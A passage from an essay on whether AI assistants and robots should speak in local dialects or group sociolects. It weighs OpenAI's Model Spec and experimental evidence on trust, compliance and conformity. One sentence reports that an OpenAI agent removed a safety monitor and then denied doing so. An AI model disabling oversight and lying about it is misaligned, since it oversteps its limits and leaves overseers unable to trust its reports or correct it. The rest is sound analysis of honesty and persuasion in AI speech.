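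Country-specific versions raise the question of how much a company may change besides the language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) sorts its principles into levels of authority. The weakest are "guidelines", which a model may drop based on context alone. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implies permission to swear. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization must never override anything above that level, except to comply with the law. This commitment is one of the "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the 2026 version. A Yorkshire edition of ChatGPT could therefore change the default tone but not the stronger rules.

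That commitment doesn't bind the clinic, because OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on its models to follow it. These businesses count as developers, whose instructions outrank those of users. Developers may also request a perspective. A supplier could therefore instruct the assistant to speak as a member of the community, and the request would be explicit even though no patient had made it. On the intermediate view, only the patient's own request would count.

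In 2025, OpenAI justified giving developers so much freedom by arguing that those who restrict users too much would lose customers to competitors. This is reasonable for restrictions that users notice, such as a refusal to discuss a subject. But competition is a weak safeguard against false claims of membership, because patients who believe the assistant is local have no reason to complain or look for another clinic.

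OpenAI's *Model release notes* for 22 January 2026 describe a default ChatGPT personality that adapts its tone to the context, and settings that let users change the base style, warmth and use of emoji. Users can choose how ChatGPT speaks without choosing an identity, though a dialect would be harder to separate from identity.

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Either approach could forbid a false "we". Rules make it easier for outsiders to check whether the model has complied. An emphasis on character may work better in unforeseen cases, since an honest speaker would avoid giving a false impression even if no rule mentioned dialect. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, which leaves models and readers with little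 guidance about difficult cases.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Hard cases

The greeting robot says "As-salamu Alaikum" ("peace be upon you") to visitors from the United Arab Emirates. The phrase is both an everyday courtesy and a traditional Muslim greeting, and how a listener interprets it depends on where she is. In Dubai, a polite visitor of any faith might say it, so it is weak evidence of the speaker's religion. At the Yorkshire clinic, where most callers say "hello" or "ey up", it is much stronger evidence that the speaker is a Muslim. In the model by McElreath and colleagues,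 markers similarly carry little information deep inside a cultural area and more near its borders.

It also matters who speaks first. If a patient opens with the greeting, the assistant can return it, because ignoring it would be rude and the reply mainly acknowledges what she said. If the assistant opens with the greeting because of her surname, it is guessing at her religion and implying that it shares her faith. Some believers may not want to hear a blessing from a machine, whoever says it first, while others would find its absence cold, and the assistant can't work out from a general rule which a particular caller would prefer.

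A second difficulty is that a dialect may be the only form of a language that someone reads or follows easily. Arabic speakers grow up with a regional variety and learn the standard language largely at school. A Moroccan who left school early may be fluent in Moroccan Arabic and still struggle with an official letter. The regional variety helps her understand, so the intermediate view recommends it. But its familiar words inevitably carry associations. The developer can reduce these by leaving out kinship phrases and invented life stories, but the agent may still sound like someone from her community.

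She may also be unable to choose it, because a menu written in the standard language is least useful to the people who need an alternative. The clinic could play a short spoken sample of each variety, or the assistant could reply in the variety she uses and then offer to change. The second option relies on a guess about her, which is easier to justify when a misunderstanding could harm her and she can correct the guess with one word.

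The third problem is that standard varieties are social markers too. To many British listeners, received pronunciation suggests an expensive education, and standard English in an official letter suggests authority. A patient who would question a neighbour's advice about her tablets might accept the same advice in a newsreader's voice. The greeting robot's "neutral" greeting isn't fully neutral either, since it has to be in some language. Developers who check only regional speech for false signals are treating educated speech as neutral when it isn't.

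Defenders of the intermediate view can answer part of this by applying the rule against claiming membership to every group, including professions. An assistant that says "we doctors recommend" claims to belong to a profession, which is at least as misleading as "we here" and more likely to affect how a patient takes her tablets. Developers can remove that phrase, but they can't remove the prestige that listeners attach to the accent.

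### What user choice settles

Letting people choose how an agent speaks resolves many of these cases. The woman who speaks Moroccan Arabic gets words she understands, and the patient who finds imitation dialect insulting never has to hear it. Choice also weakens the charge of deception, because someone who has just picked a voice from a list knows the agent could have used another.

Letting patients choose dialect works less well for those who never choose. With the invented clinic figures, if patients who had picked dialect asked only a tenth of the questions, the gain would shrink from 27 accepted right answers per 100 questions to about 2.7. Supporters of local speech could fairly call the lost gain a waste. Asking every patient on the first call would reach more people than a hidden menu, but the clinic would still have to choose a voice for that question.

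A user's choice doesn't cover other listeners either. If the patient has the assistant write to her landlord in dialect, the landlord hasn't chosen the dialect and may draw conclusions about whoever wrote the letter. KIberblick describes a related principle in OpenAI's rules, that information suited to a private reply may be out of place in a message to someone else. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. The same caution makes sense for style. A robot in a hospital lobby has a harder problem, because it may be talking to six people who would each choose differently.

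Some users will ask the assistant to claim membership. A lonely patient might want it to talk to her as a fellow Catholic and say "we" about the Church. The intermediate view permits this because she set up the pretence. She should still be able to end it easily, so the assistant should answer truthfully if she sincerely asks whether it believes, and it shouldn't treat one evening's request as permanent. Nobody can be sure that she will still see it as a pretence after months of conversation.

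One user also can't consent on behalf of a group. A student with no connection to African American English might select it because he finds it funny, and the assistant would then be performing other people's speech for his amusement. He isn't deceived and he got what he asked for, so the intermediate view as stated gives no reason to object. Speakers of the variety might well object, and his choice doesn't address their objection.

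## Whether robots with local speech and manners are trusted more

In the invented figures for the clinic, patients accept 60% of the answers they hear in standard English and 90% of those they hear in dialect. Experiments with robots give little reason to expect such a large gain. People preferred a robot that spoke or behaved in a familiar way in some experiments, but in others it made no difference or they preferred the standard language. Most of the experiments measured people's opinions of the robot, and only a few recorded whether people followed its advice.

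### Dialect against the standard language

*Ick bin een Berlina* (Kühne et al., 2024) showed 120 native German speakers a 31-second video of a small humanoid robot, NAO, talking about a Picasso painting. One man had recorded the speech twice, in standard German and in Berlin dialect, and each participant heard one version. They then filled in questionnaires, on a scale of 1 to 7, about how much they trusted the robot and how competent it seemed.

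Trust averaged 4.72 for the robot that spoke standard German and 4.59 for the one that spoke dialect. The gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and chance could easily produce it (p = 0.56). The competence ratings were even closer, at 3.83 and 3.78. The 95% confidence interval for dialect's effect on trust runs from a loss of about 0.55 points to a gain of about 0.30, so dialect could still modestly lower or raise trust. But a large average gain is unlikely, at least for people from Berlin and the surrounding region who watch a short video.

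Opposite reactions could cancel out in the average, so the researchers also asked participants how well they spoke the Berlin dialect and how often they used it. People who said they spoke it well trusted the dialect-speaking robot more. Each standard deviation of self-rated skill went with about 0.29 points more trust, and skill explained about 7% of the variation in trust. How often people spoke the dialect was not a significant predictor. Kühne and colleagues suggest that skill matters more than use because being able to speak a dialect is part of how people see themselves, while using it is only a behavior.

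It is plausible that people trust a robot more when it speaks a dialect they speak well themselves, but this experiment doesn't establish it. For trust in the robot that spoke dialect, the standardised coefficients for skill in the dialect and use of it were close, at 0.27 and 0.21, but only the one for skill passed the usual threshold for significance. It was also the only one of eight such tests to pass before the researchers added controls for age, gender, length of residence and device. If there were no real effects, eight independent tests would still produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. For trust in the robot that spoke standard German, the coefficient for skill was only 0.09, but with about 60 people per robot, the gap between 0.27 and 0.09 could also be due to chance.

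Earlier studies that Kühne and colleagues summarise point in several directions.

| Robot or agent | Speech | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot whose accent people could choose | British accents | 37% wanted standard southern English, about 4% wanted their own accent |
| Synthetic agent in Austria | Standard Austrian accent | Seemed better educated and more trustworthy, competent, polite and serious |
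| Robot in Germany | Franconian dialect | Seemed more competent, especially to people who often spoke dialect |
| Hotel robot, shown online in Germany | Franconian dialect | No effect on acceptance or attitudes |
| Virtual robot in Germany | Rhine-Ruhr dialect | More likeable, whatever the listener's own speech |
| Care robot in Switzerland | Local dialect | More positive attitudes |
| Robot in Norwegian hospitals | Trøndersk dialect | Greater acceptance |

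The British result concerns what people want, which may differ from what they trust. Someone might ask for a newsreader's voice because machines usually sound that way, and still warm to a robot with their own accent. The two Franconian results are harder to reconcile because they concern the same dialect. They may differ because the hotel robot used a speech synthesiser, while Kühne and colleagues used a human voice. Dialect speakers, who were the most likely to notice the synthesiser's mistakes, tended to like the hotel robot slightly less than other people did, though the difference wasn't significant.

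The status of the dialect explains some of the remaining disagreement. Germans associate the Berlin dialect with the working class, and the media often present its speakers as simple but likeable. A meta-analysis by Fuertes and colleagues found that listeners generally judge people who speak a dialect as less competent. In German-speaking Switzerland, dialect separates insiders from outsiders, but doctors and bank managers speak it too, so a robot that speaks it can sound local without sounding uneducated.

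### Dialect and compliance

*Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a robot's way of speaking changes how readily people follow its recommendations. The paper distinguishes practical knowledge, which a robot shows by giving relevant facts, from rhetorical ability, which it shows by phrasing them as an expert speaker would. For example, a robot recommending a castle could say when it was built or invite listeners to imagine standing on the walls.

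The second experiment, with 32 participants, compared robots that spoke Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news broadcasts and official documents, with robots that spoke the local dialect. More people complied with the robots that spoke the standard language. Knowledge and rhetoric mattered most for the robots that spoke dialect, and people followed those robots more when they showed both. Speaking the standard language seems to have given robots some authority regardless of what they said, while robots that spoke dialect seem to have needed knowledge and rhetoric to gain it.

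With only 32 people, this result is only suggestive, but it counts against the assumption that a local voice makes people less critical. If patients at the clinic reacted the same way, they would examine the dialect assistant's advice more closely, and uncritical trust would be a greater concern with the standard voice. Received pronunciation might have a similar effect in Yorkshire, though it isn't closely equivalent to a language that people learn at school and seldom speak at home.

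### Advice in a familiar style

*When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) provides the strongest evidence that a familiar manner changes behaviour. Chinese and American participants worked in teams with a robot, and the researchers measured how much participants changed their decisions after its recommendations. The experiment involved 320 people in 160 teams, half of them in each country, according to Lim and colleagues' review of 50 studies of culture and robots.

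The robot gave its advice either explicitly, for example by saying "take the rope", or implicitly, by remarking that people in this situation have often been glad of a rope. Researchers usually associate the direct style with American conversation and the indirect style with Chinese conversation. Participants were more likely to follow the robot's advice when its style was normal in their own culture. But the Chinese participants also had a more negative attitude to robots, which a familiar style didn't cancel out, and they relied less on the advice as a result.

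Two smaller studies support this result for Chinese participants. In *Responsiveness to robots* (2009), Wang's group found that Chinese participants responded more to robots with an implicit style. Rau and colleagues compared 16 Chinese and 16 German participants, and the Chinese participants found implicit robots more likeable, trustworthy and credible, and accepted more of their recommendations. The three studies are not fully independent, because Rau worked on all of them and the two by Wang's group have the same five authors.

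People may have followed the familiar style because the robot seemed to be one of them and they trusted it more, or because they understood it better and weren't offended by it. An American who hears that others were glad of a rope may not realise that this is a recommendation, and a Chinese participant may find a blunt instruction from a machine rude. On the second explanation, the robot succeeded by communicating clearly and inoffensively, as the intermediate view recommends. People could have responded this way without thinking the robot belonged to their group.

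The first experiment by Andrist and colleagues also compared cultures, with 48 Lebanese participants who heard robots speak Arabic and 48 Americans who heard robots speak English. Rhetoric mattered more in Arabic. Lebanese participants were more likely than Americans to comply with eloquent robots, and Americans were more likely than Lebanese to comply with robots that gave plenty of facts with little eloquence. Yet on questionnaires, Americans rated the robots overall as more credible and sociable, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed the difference in compliance.

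This result is awkward for companies that want to localise an assistant responsibly, because making it more eloquent would make it more persuasive in Beirut without making its information more accurate. Neither this experiment nor the one by Wang and colleagues tested whether a familiar style helps people tell good advice from bad.

### When good manners suggest membership

Politeness can also make a robot seem like a member of the group. Lim and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues with 48 native Arabic speakers and 44 native English speakers in Qatar. The robot was a mannequin with a monitor for a head. When it couldn't answer a question, it said either that it didn't know or that it was sorry but didn't know. Arabic speakers preferred the apology. Compared with the English speakers, they also rated the polite robot as warmer and closer to them, and accepted it more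 as a member of their own group.

This is a problem for the intermediate view, which allows manners and restricts claims of membership. An apology doesn't imply that the speaker is local, since any courteous outsider would make one. If listeners still begin to treat the machine as one of their own, a developer can't prevent that by removing "we here". But the study measured an attitude, and people may call a robot part of their group in a questionnaire without relying on it as they would on a neighbour.

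Politeness also seemed to make participants' memory of the conversation less accurate. If that holds up in other experiments, it would matter at a clinic, where a patient needs to remember when to stop eating. A developer could easily test this by asking patients to repeat their instructions after a polite call and after a plain one.

### Names and places of origin

A robot can seem local without speaking. In *Social categorization of social robots*, Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012) asked German participants to rate a robot after telling them either that it was called Armin and came from Germany or that it was called Arman and came from Turkey. Participants rated the German robot more favourably, felt closer to it and were more interested in contact with it. They also anthropomorphised it more, for example by attributing more of a mind to it.

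All of these are attitudes. The name and the place of manufacture also changed together, so the result doesn't show the effect of the name alone. In a study of 139 French participants that Lim and colleagues cite, saying which country had made a robot was enough to evoke national stereotypes and change how competent and warm it seemed. The comparison between the German and Turkish names was also between a familiar group and a foreign one, so the German name may have raised the ratings, or the Turkish name may have lowered them because of prejudice. A clinic choosing between dialect and standard English isn't choosing between a local voice and a foreign one, so it should expect a smaller difference.

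In this study, a sign of group membership made machines seem more human. That is relevant to the earlier question of whether local speech has the same effect, although the sign was a label rather than a way of speaking.

In-group labels don't affect everyone equally. Evers and colleagues, also in the review, studied 67 Americans and 68 Chinese. The Chinese participants were more comfortable with an assistant, robot or human, when the scenario presented it as a member of their group. The Americans said they would trust and comply with both kinds of assistant more than the Chinese did. Makatchev and colleagues gave a robot receptionist in Doha the face and manners of either an Arabic or an American English speaker, and found no evidence that people preferred the one that matched them. They had only 30 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

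### Greetings in Egypt and Japan

*Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction* (Trovato, Zecca and colleagues, 2013) tested robot greetings on 31 Egyptian and 30 Japanese participants. They believed they were on a video call with two robots in a Tokyo laboratory, but they were watching recordings of one robot in two colour schemes. As KOBIAN, it bowed, said "Konnichi wa" and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. As AL-BIAN, it raised a hand, gave an Arabic greeting and spoke English with an Arabic accent. Everyone saw both versions, in random order.

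Egyptians preferred AL-BIAN and Japanese preferred KOBIAN. On a five-point scale of cultural closeness, Egyptians with no experience of Japan rated AL-BIAN about half a point closer, and Japanese with no experience of the Middle East rated KOBIAN 0.6 points closer. Participants who knew the other culture, or were interested in it, fell in between. Ratings of how relaxed and calm people felt did not change significantly.

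An examiner also noted frowns, smiles and other reactions. The Egyptians without experience of Japan showed an average of 0.83 negative signs towards KOBIAN and 0.06 towards AL-BIAN. They returned 26% of AL-BIAN's greetings and 12.5% of KOBIAN's. Japanese participants without experience of the Middle East returned 21% of KOBIAN's greetings and 4% of AL-BIAN's. The examiner could see who was reacting to which robot, which may have influenced the notes on facial expressions, though judging whether someone returned a greeting is less subjective.

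But the greeting may not have been the main cause. Of the reasons participants gave for their choice, 42% were about language or how easy the robot was to understand. Egyptians without experience of Japan liked AL-BIAN's English 1.39 points more than KOBIAN's, but its gestures only 0.17 points more. They may have been reacting mainly to an unfamiliar accent that was hard to follow. Trovato and colleagues argue that more than language was involved, citing a Japanese participant who gave both robots the middle score on every question and then chose KOBIAN without giving a reason. That single choice could have been random. They propose a better test, in which both robots speak a language foreign to the participants and only the gestures differ.

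Even a familiar robot got far fewer replies than a person did. Japanese participants without experience of the Middle East returned 75% of the greetings of the Japanese student who introduced KOBIAN, more than three times their rate for the robot. Some said they didn't think the robot could hear them, and one said, "I don't think I will be considered impolite if I don't answer." This participant didn't feel obliged to follow the local rule toward the robot, even though the robot followed it. A robot's good manners may therefore make people more comfortable without making them treat it as a member of the community.

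The experiment didn't measure trust. Its participants preferred the familiar robot, but nobody asked them to rely on it for anything.

### Going along with a robot's wrong answers

If local speech makes people defer more to a robot, that matters most when the robot is wrong. None of the experiments so far was designed to test what people do in that case. Research on conformity was designed to test this, but it didn't vary how local the robots seemed.

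In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but the others in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with them at least some of the time. Brandstetter and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with a group of robots and added a task on the past tense of English verbs. Participants conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

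Vollmer and colleagues found the same for adults in 2018, using three small humanoid robots and Asch's line task. Children aged seven to nine behaved differently. They answered 87% of questions correctly when alone and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers with the robots present matched the robots' answers.

Also in 2018, Salomons and colleagues showed that adults will sometimes follow robots too. They suspected that adults had resisted because the adults could see that the robots were wrong. They had 30 people play a game with three robots in which no answer was objectively right. Everyone gave a first answer and then a final one. Participants who saw the robots' answers in between changed to match them 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not. Many stopped following the robots after the robots chose an answer that turned out to be incorrect.

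People conform mainly to avoid the group's disapproval or because they think the group knows something they don't. Adults don't seem to worry about a robot's disapproval, which would explain why they ignored the robots in the line task. But when adults are unsure, they can treat a robot's answer as information. Children may conform to robots for both reasons.

A patient who calls the clinic is in the position of Salomons's participants, not Asch's, because she can't see for herself whether tea with milk will spoil a blood test. Correction made Salomons's participants more careful, but nobody may ever tell her that the assistant was wrong. If she is already inclined to defer to it, a local voice could strengthen that inclination by suggesting local knowledge, such as which of the town's two surgeries does blood tests on Fridays. More speculatively, it might also make her care whether the assistant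 disapproves of her, and so bring back the social pressure that adults normally don't feel from robots. A direct test would have the same robot give right and wrong answers in dialect and in standard speech, and count how many right and wrong answers people accepted in each.

### Why the results differ

The effect of local speech depends partly on who is listening. Kühne and colleagues found weak evidence that people who speak a dialect well trust a robot that uses it more, and one of the Franconian studies found a similar pattern for perceived competence. In Egypt and Japan, people who knew the other culture had a weaker preference for the familiar robot. A clinic that uses the town's dialect with everyone would therefore be using it with some patients, including anyone who has moved there from elsewhere, who gain nothing from it and are the most likely to misunderstand dialect uses of words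 such as "while".

Trust also depends on the dialect's prestige, which can affect perceived warmth and authority differently. Listeners may find a working-class dialect friendly and still prefer to hear medical facts in the standard language. A clinic could find that patients enjoy talking to an assistant that uses the dialect but follow fewer of its instructions.

The robot's job also matters, since people may like a robot as a local figure but not want it as their doctor. Lim and colleagues describe two studies in which the public in the United Arab Emirates met an Arabic-speaking robot modelled on Ibn Sina, the medieval philosopher and physician. In a shopping mall, visitors from the Gulf liked it more than visitors from African countries did. But at a technology exhibition, visitors from the Gulf were among those who disliked the idea of being treated by a humanoid robot.

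Local style can also be irrelevant to the task. Lim and colleagues suggest that robots may not need culturally specific behaviour for general purposes such as helping with a physical task, because people are good at learning to work with others whose habits differ from theirs. Nobody has to trust what a hospital laundry robot says, but patients must understand and believe a robot that explains how to take their tablets, so its manner of speaking is more likely to matter.

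Most of these experiments were done before robots could hold an open conversation, and many used recordings, scripts or robots with a narrow range of responses. Someone who watches NAO talk about a painting for 31 seconds has little to judge it by except its voice and appearance. A patient who talks to a modern assistant for ten minutes can ask it questions, catch its mistakes and find out whether it understands her. The dialect might then matter less, because she has better evidence. It might also be more convincing, because an assistant that can joke and argue in dialect seems much more like a local than a robot with two memorised sentences.

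More recent work suggests that a robot's reputation may matter as well as its manners. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan about a cleaning robot shown in a picture. In both countries, trust and favourable social norms about such robots were the strongest positive predictors of whether people would accept it in their city. The study didn't vary the robot's speech or manners, and it used an algorithm to infer causes from the survey answers, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. But if the pattern is right, a patient's willingness to use the clinic's assistant may depend more on what her neighbours think of it than on whether it uses local words such as "nowt".

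Passersby helped the Manitoba robot Sam for longer when it matched their background. This is still one of the few cases in which people outside a laboratory gave a machine something of value because it seemed familiar. Sam spoke to one person at a time and asked for a few minutes of work. Researchers can now use text chatbots to test the same idea on a group's written language, with more people and with advice that is sometimes wrong.

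## Whether chatbots that use a group's language are trusted more

Local speech did not reliably make people trust robots more, and it has done little better for text chatbots. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that wrote in a minority's sociolect on people who used that sociolect. The study measured what participants thought of each chatbot and how often they accepted its help.

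### Two sociolects and some hard questions

The researchers recruited 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used Queer slang, much of which comes from drag culture. Everyone watched two short clips, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. After each clip they got ten questions about details that most viewers miss, such as the colour of a woman's watch.

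For each question, an AI agent showed participants the opening of an answer but not the rest. Participants could use the agent's response or work the question out alone. The agent wrote in standard English for one clip and in the participant's sociolect for the other. In African American English, "Of course, I think it's" became "Fa sho, I feel like it's". In Queer slang, "Hi friend, I'm fairly certain it's" became "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's". GPT-4 had helped write the phrases in advance. Participants expected to gain points for accepting right answers and lose them for accepting wrong ones, though nobody kept score.

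Participants never saw an answer, so they couldn't judge whether it was plausible, and only the agent's language could sway them. This isolates the effect of style, but it doesn't test whether familiar language makes people worse at spotting a wrong answer, which is the question that matters most at the clinic.

The statistical tests covered only the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 users of Queer slang who said one agent was definitely using the sociolect and the other wasn't using it at all. They excluded anyone who noticed only a hint of it, as a patient might if an agent occasionally said "nowt". In the table, d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Social presence means a sense of human warmth and contact.

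| Measure | African American English | Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, standard English | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Suggestions accepted, sociolect | 68.4% (d = 0.12) | 68.7% (d = 0.08, not significant) |
| Trust | Higher for standard English (d = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard English (d = 0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Higher for sociolect (d = 0.22) | Higher for sociolect (d = 0.25) |
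| Social presence | No significant difference | Higher for sociolect (d = 0.23) |
| Preferred the standard agent | 70% (d = 0.44) | 50% |

Basoah and colleagues write in their abstract that both groups relied more on the chatbot that used standard English. Their results support this only for African American English. Reliance was 3.5 percentage points lower with African American English and 2.5 points lower with Queer slang, but chance could fairly easily produce the Queer slang difference (p = 0.09). The two drops are still too similar to show that the groups behaved differently. The groups differ more clearly in trust and preference.

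People's opinions of the agents differed much more than their behaviour. Seven in ten speakers of African American English preferred the standard agent, but they accepted only about one more suggestion in 30 from it. In both groups, people accepted about 73% of suggestions from the agent they preferred and 67% from the other. If the clinic's patients reacted like the speakers of African American English, using dialect would reduce the number of right answers they accepted by about three per 100 questions. In the invented figures, it raised that number by 27.

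Even that small gap may not come from the sociolect. The Queer slang versions changed only the greeting. The African American English versions also reworded the agent's expressions of certainty, sometimes making it sound less sure. "I'm fairly certain" became "kinda certain", and "I believe it's" became "think it's". The researchers took the standard phrases from earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, in which people relied on "I believe it's" 64% of the time and on "I think it's" 44% of the time. If the same 20-point drop occurred here for that phrase, one of ten, it would lower average acceptance by 2 points, more than half of the gap. The rewording could also help explain why trust fell for African American English and not for Queer slang.

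### Why people preferred standard English

Participants also explained which agent they preferred. Their comments suggest that the imitation was poor, that they were uncomfortable with a machine or its makers imitating them, or that they expected machines to speak formally. The researchers sorted the comments by theme, and the table shows how many fell under the themes most relevant to each explanation. The counts include participants who failed the check on whether they had noticed the sociolect, and one comment could count under several themes.

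| Explanation | African American English (498 people) | Queer slang (487 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor imitation | Unnatural: 17; like a joke: 13 | Exaggerated: 34 |
| Discomfort with who is imitating | Disrespectful: 7 | Disrespectful: 26 |
| Machines should speak formally | Liked the standard agent's formality: 58; found it normal for an AI: 19 | Liked the standard agent's formality: 60; found slang not normal for an AI: 18 |

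Complaints about poor imitation were often specific. One user of Queer slang objected that "even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly", and another thought the agent sounded like "a straight person attempting to write a gay person speaking". The researchers' method of choosing phrases may have contributed to the poor imitation. A phrase qualified if at least four of five online raters, who could be of any background, matched it to the right group. Exaggeration makes a dialect easier to recognise, so caricatures pass this test easily.

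In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to rate passages that continued an interview or a social media post. Some continuations were the speaker's own words, and others came from one of three language models that had seen a few examples of real African American English. Without knowing which were which, the raters found the models' text as authentic as the human speech and didn't consider it mocking or offensive.

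So poor imitation isn't inevitable. But these raters were judging how a Black American might go on talking in an interview, where African American English wouldn't be surprising. The same words could seem forced when a chatbot uses them to introduce an answer about a card trick. Better imitation might therefore remove only some of the objections.

In their discussion, Basoah and colleagues emphasise discomfort with the imitator as the explanation. They suggest that people may use a sociolect when they can identify with its group, which a language model can't do however well it writes. One participant didn't "like the idea of AI using such language", particularly if the programmer wasn't Black. This objection is close to the argument from appropriation, and more accurate imitation wouldn't address it.

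The comments support this explanation less than one might expect. Only seven speakers of African American English called the agent disrespectful, though others may have felt this without writing about it. Users of Queer slang complained more often about both disrespect and exaggeration, yet their trust didn't fall. If disrespect or clumsy imitation were the main reason for lower trust, speakers of African American English should have complained more. This comparison is only rough, because the researchers used a separate list of themes for each group.

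Speakers of African American English most often praised the agent that used standard English for being easy to understand (78 comments) or formal (58), and 27 called it reliable. Several associated African American English with a lack of education, and one wrote that the agent using it sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". People can come to share teachers' and employers' judgments of their speech. Similarly, people complied more with Arabic-speaking robots that used the standard language.

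People may also have learned from chatbots that machines write standard English. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, sent models the same request in several varieties of English and measured how much of the difference carried over into the replies. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all. Five chatbots in public use scored at most 0.009 for African American English, between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling, and between 0.12 and 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin. Someone who writes to a chatbot in African American English therefore almost always gets standard English back, so a reply that begins "Fa sho" is a surprise.

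The setting also matters. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans how an AI should write in seven situations, including work, customer service and text messages. Most wanted it either to use mainstream English or to let them switch between that and African American English. In casual settings, they were more open to African American English and to letting the system adapt by itself. Basoah and colleagues may have tested African American English in a setting where its speakers are less open to it, because answering factual questions for points is closer to work than to chatting with a friend.

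On balance, the expectation of formality and the less confident wording best explain the lower trust among speakers of African American English. But participants' comments can't confirm this, because people don't always know why they trust something. Researchers could test the explanations separately by having speakers of the dialect write the phrases, telling some participants that Black developers built the agent, and giving the agent a casual task. If formality is the main reason, only the casual task should make much difference.

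Many people enjoyed the sociolects too. The agent that used Queer slang received 156 comments about positive feelings, by far its most common kind, and one participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Speakers of African American English were more reserved, though 44 said that the agent's language felt familiar or relatable. The researchers suggest that this difference is partly because people grow up speaking African American English with their families, whereas most learn Queer slang later in life. If so, Yorkshire dialect is more like African American English, because people learn it at home, but it doesn't have the same history of racism, so its speakers might react more mildly.

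These results also partly show whether group language makes machines seem more human. Queer slang did, but African American English didn't. People felt more warmth from the agent when it used queer slang, but they didn't trust it more or accept more of its suggestions.

### How much dialect to use

Speakers of a dialect may want a chatbot to use some of the dialect's features but not others. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked native speakers of nine national varieties of English, linguists where possible, to mark which features on a standard list of grammatical features people use and which an AI should use in its replies. They rejected up to 90% of the features for AI replies, depending on the variety. All of them said, for example, that people often use "like" as a filler ("I am, like, really tired") but that a chatbot shouldn't.

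Americans who speak the standard variety also use that filler, so shame about a low-status dialect can't be the only reason people want machines to write formally. People expect writing to be tidier than speech, whoever writes it. This suggests that patients at the clinic might accept "nowt" and local spellings in a text message but find an imitation of the town's grammar absurd.

Older reference works can make an imitation of a dialect worse. When an earlier system followed the same list to produce Irish English, it wrote "Thou have any tips", which the Irish annotators rejected as archaic. Oh and colleagues' version used "hot press", the Irish name for a linen cupboard, and "ye" for "you". A developer who wants a chatbot to sound local would do better to ask a few residents than to apply every feature linguists have recorded in the area.

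A chatbot that adapts to a user's dialect by itself also has to recognise it. Oh and colleagues tested 17 models, and the best identified the dialect only about 70% of the time. The models often mistook Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British English. An assistant that guesses could therefore address a patient from Glasgow as if she came from London.

Training a model to match its users can make it overdo the dialect. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply used African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. This had no detectable effect on dialect features that weren't in the training examples until such pairs made up a third of the training data. By then, the model used some Singlish features up to nine times as often as the user did, and it used dialect in replies to people who had written standard English.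 The researchers then added examples that penalised too little dialect, too much dialect, and any dialect in replies to people who hadn't used it. The retrained model matched its users better without detectably imposing dialect on anyone else.

That method might answer the complaint that nobody uses slang constantly, but Kou and colleagues measured what the model wrote, not whether anyone trusted it. They leave it to the speakers of each variety to decide whether a model should use it. In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, the questions were in standard English, so the agent wasn't matching anyone when it opened with the sociolect. Participants had been asked shortly before how often they used the sociolect, and some may have felt stereotyped. Replying in kind to a patient who has just written "nowt" might be received better.

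### Written dialect and a familiar voice

A sociolect may work better in speech than in writing. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite a chatbot's standard English replies in light, medium or heavy African American English. Speakers of African American English rated the resulting chatbots on qualities such as trustworthiness, warmth and suitability for their role. The conversations covered health care, education, shopping, customer service and companionship.

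The written versions in African American English often did worse than standard English. Spoken versions with an African American voice and light use of the sociolect did better, and listeners favoured them. This fits the complaints about exaggeration, because a writer can suggest an accent only by respelling words, such as "han'" for "hand", and the heaviest versions contained more than three such changes per turn. A voice conveys the accent without odd spellings, so the wording can stay close to standard.

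The raters judged ready-made conversations instead of talking to the chatbot themselves. In the spoken versions, the person talking to the chatbot had a standard American accent, so the raters never heard it respond to someone who sounded like them. The experiment also measured opinions, not reliance. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that the results for text apply to the clinic's telephone line. Patients who would find a local accent silly in a text message might like a local voice that gives the fasting instructions in nearly standard English.

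### More humanlike chatbots in ten countries

Dialect is one of several ways to make a chatbot seem familiar. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied humanlike style more broadly in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants chatted with GPT-4o, which they knew was an AI, for about four minutes in their own language, mostly about everyday subjects such as food.

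In the first study, 1,100 people described what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it answered (23%). Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire. Questionnaires can evidently suggest ideas that people wouldn't have volunteered, which is a reason for caution about the many robot studies that relied on them.

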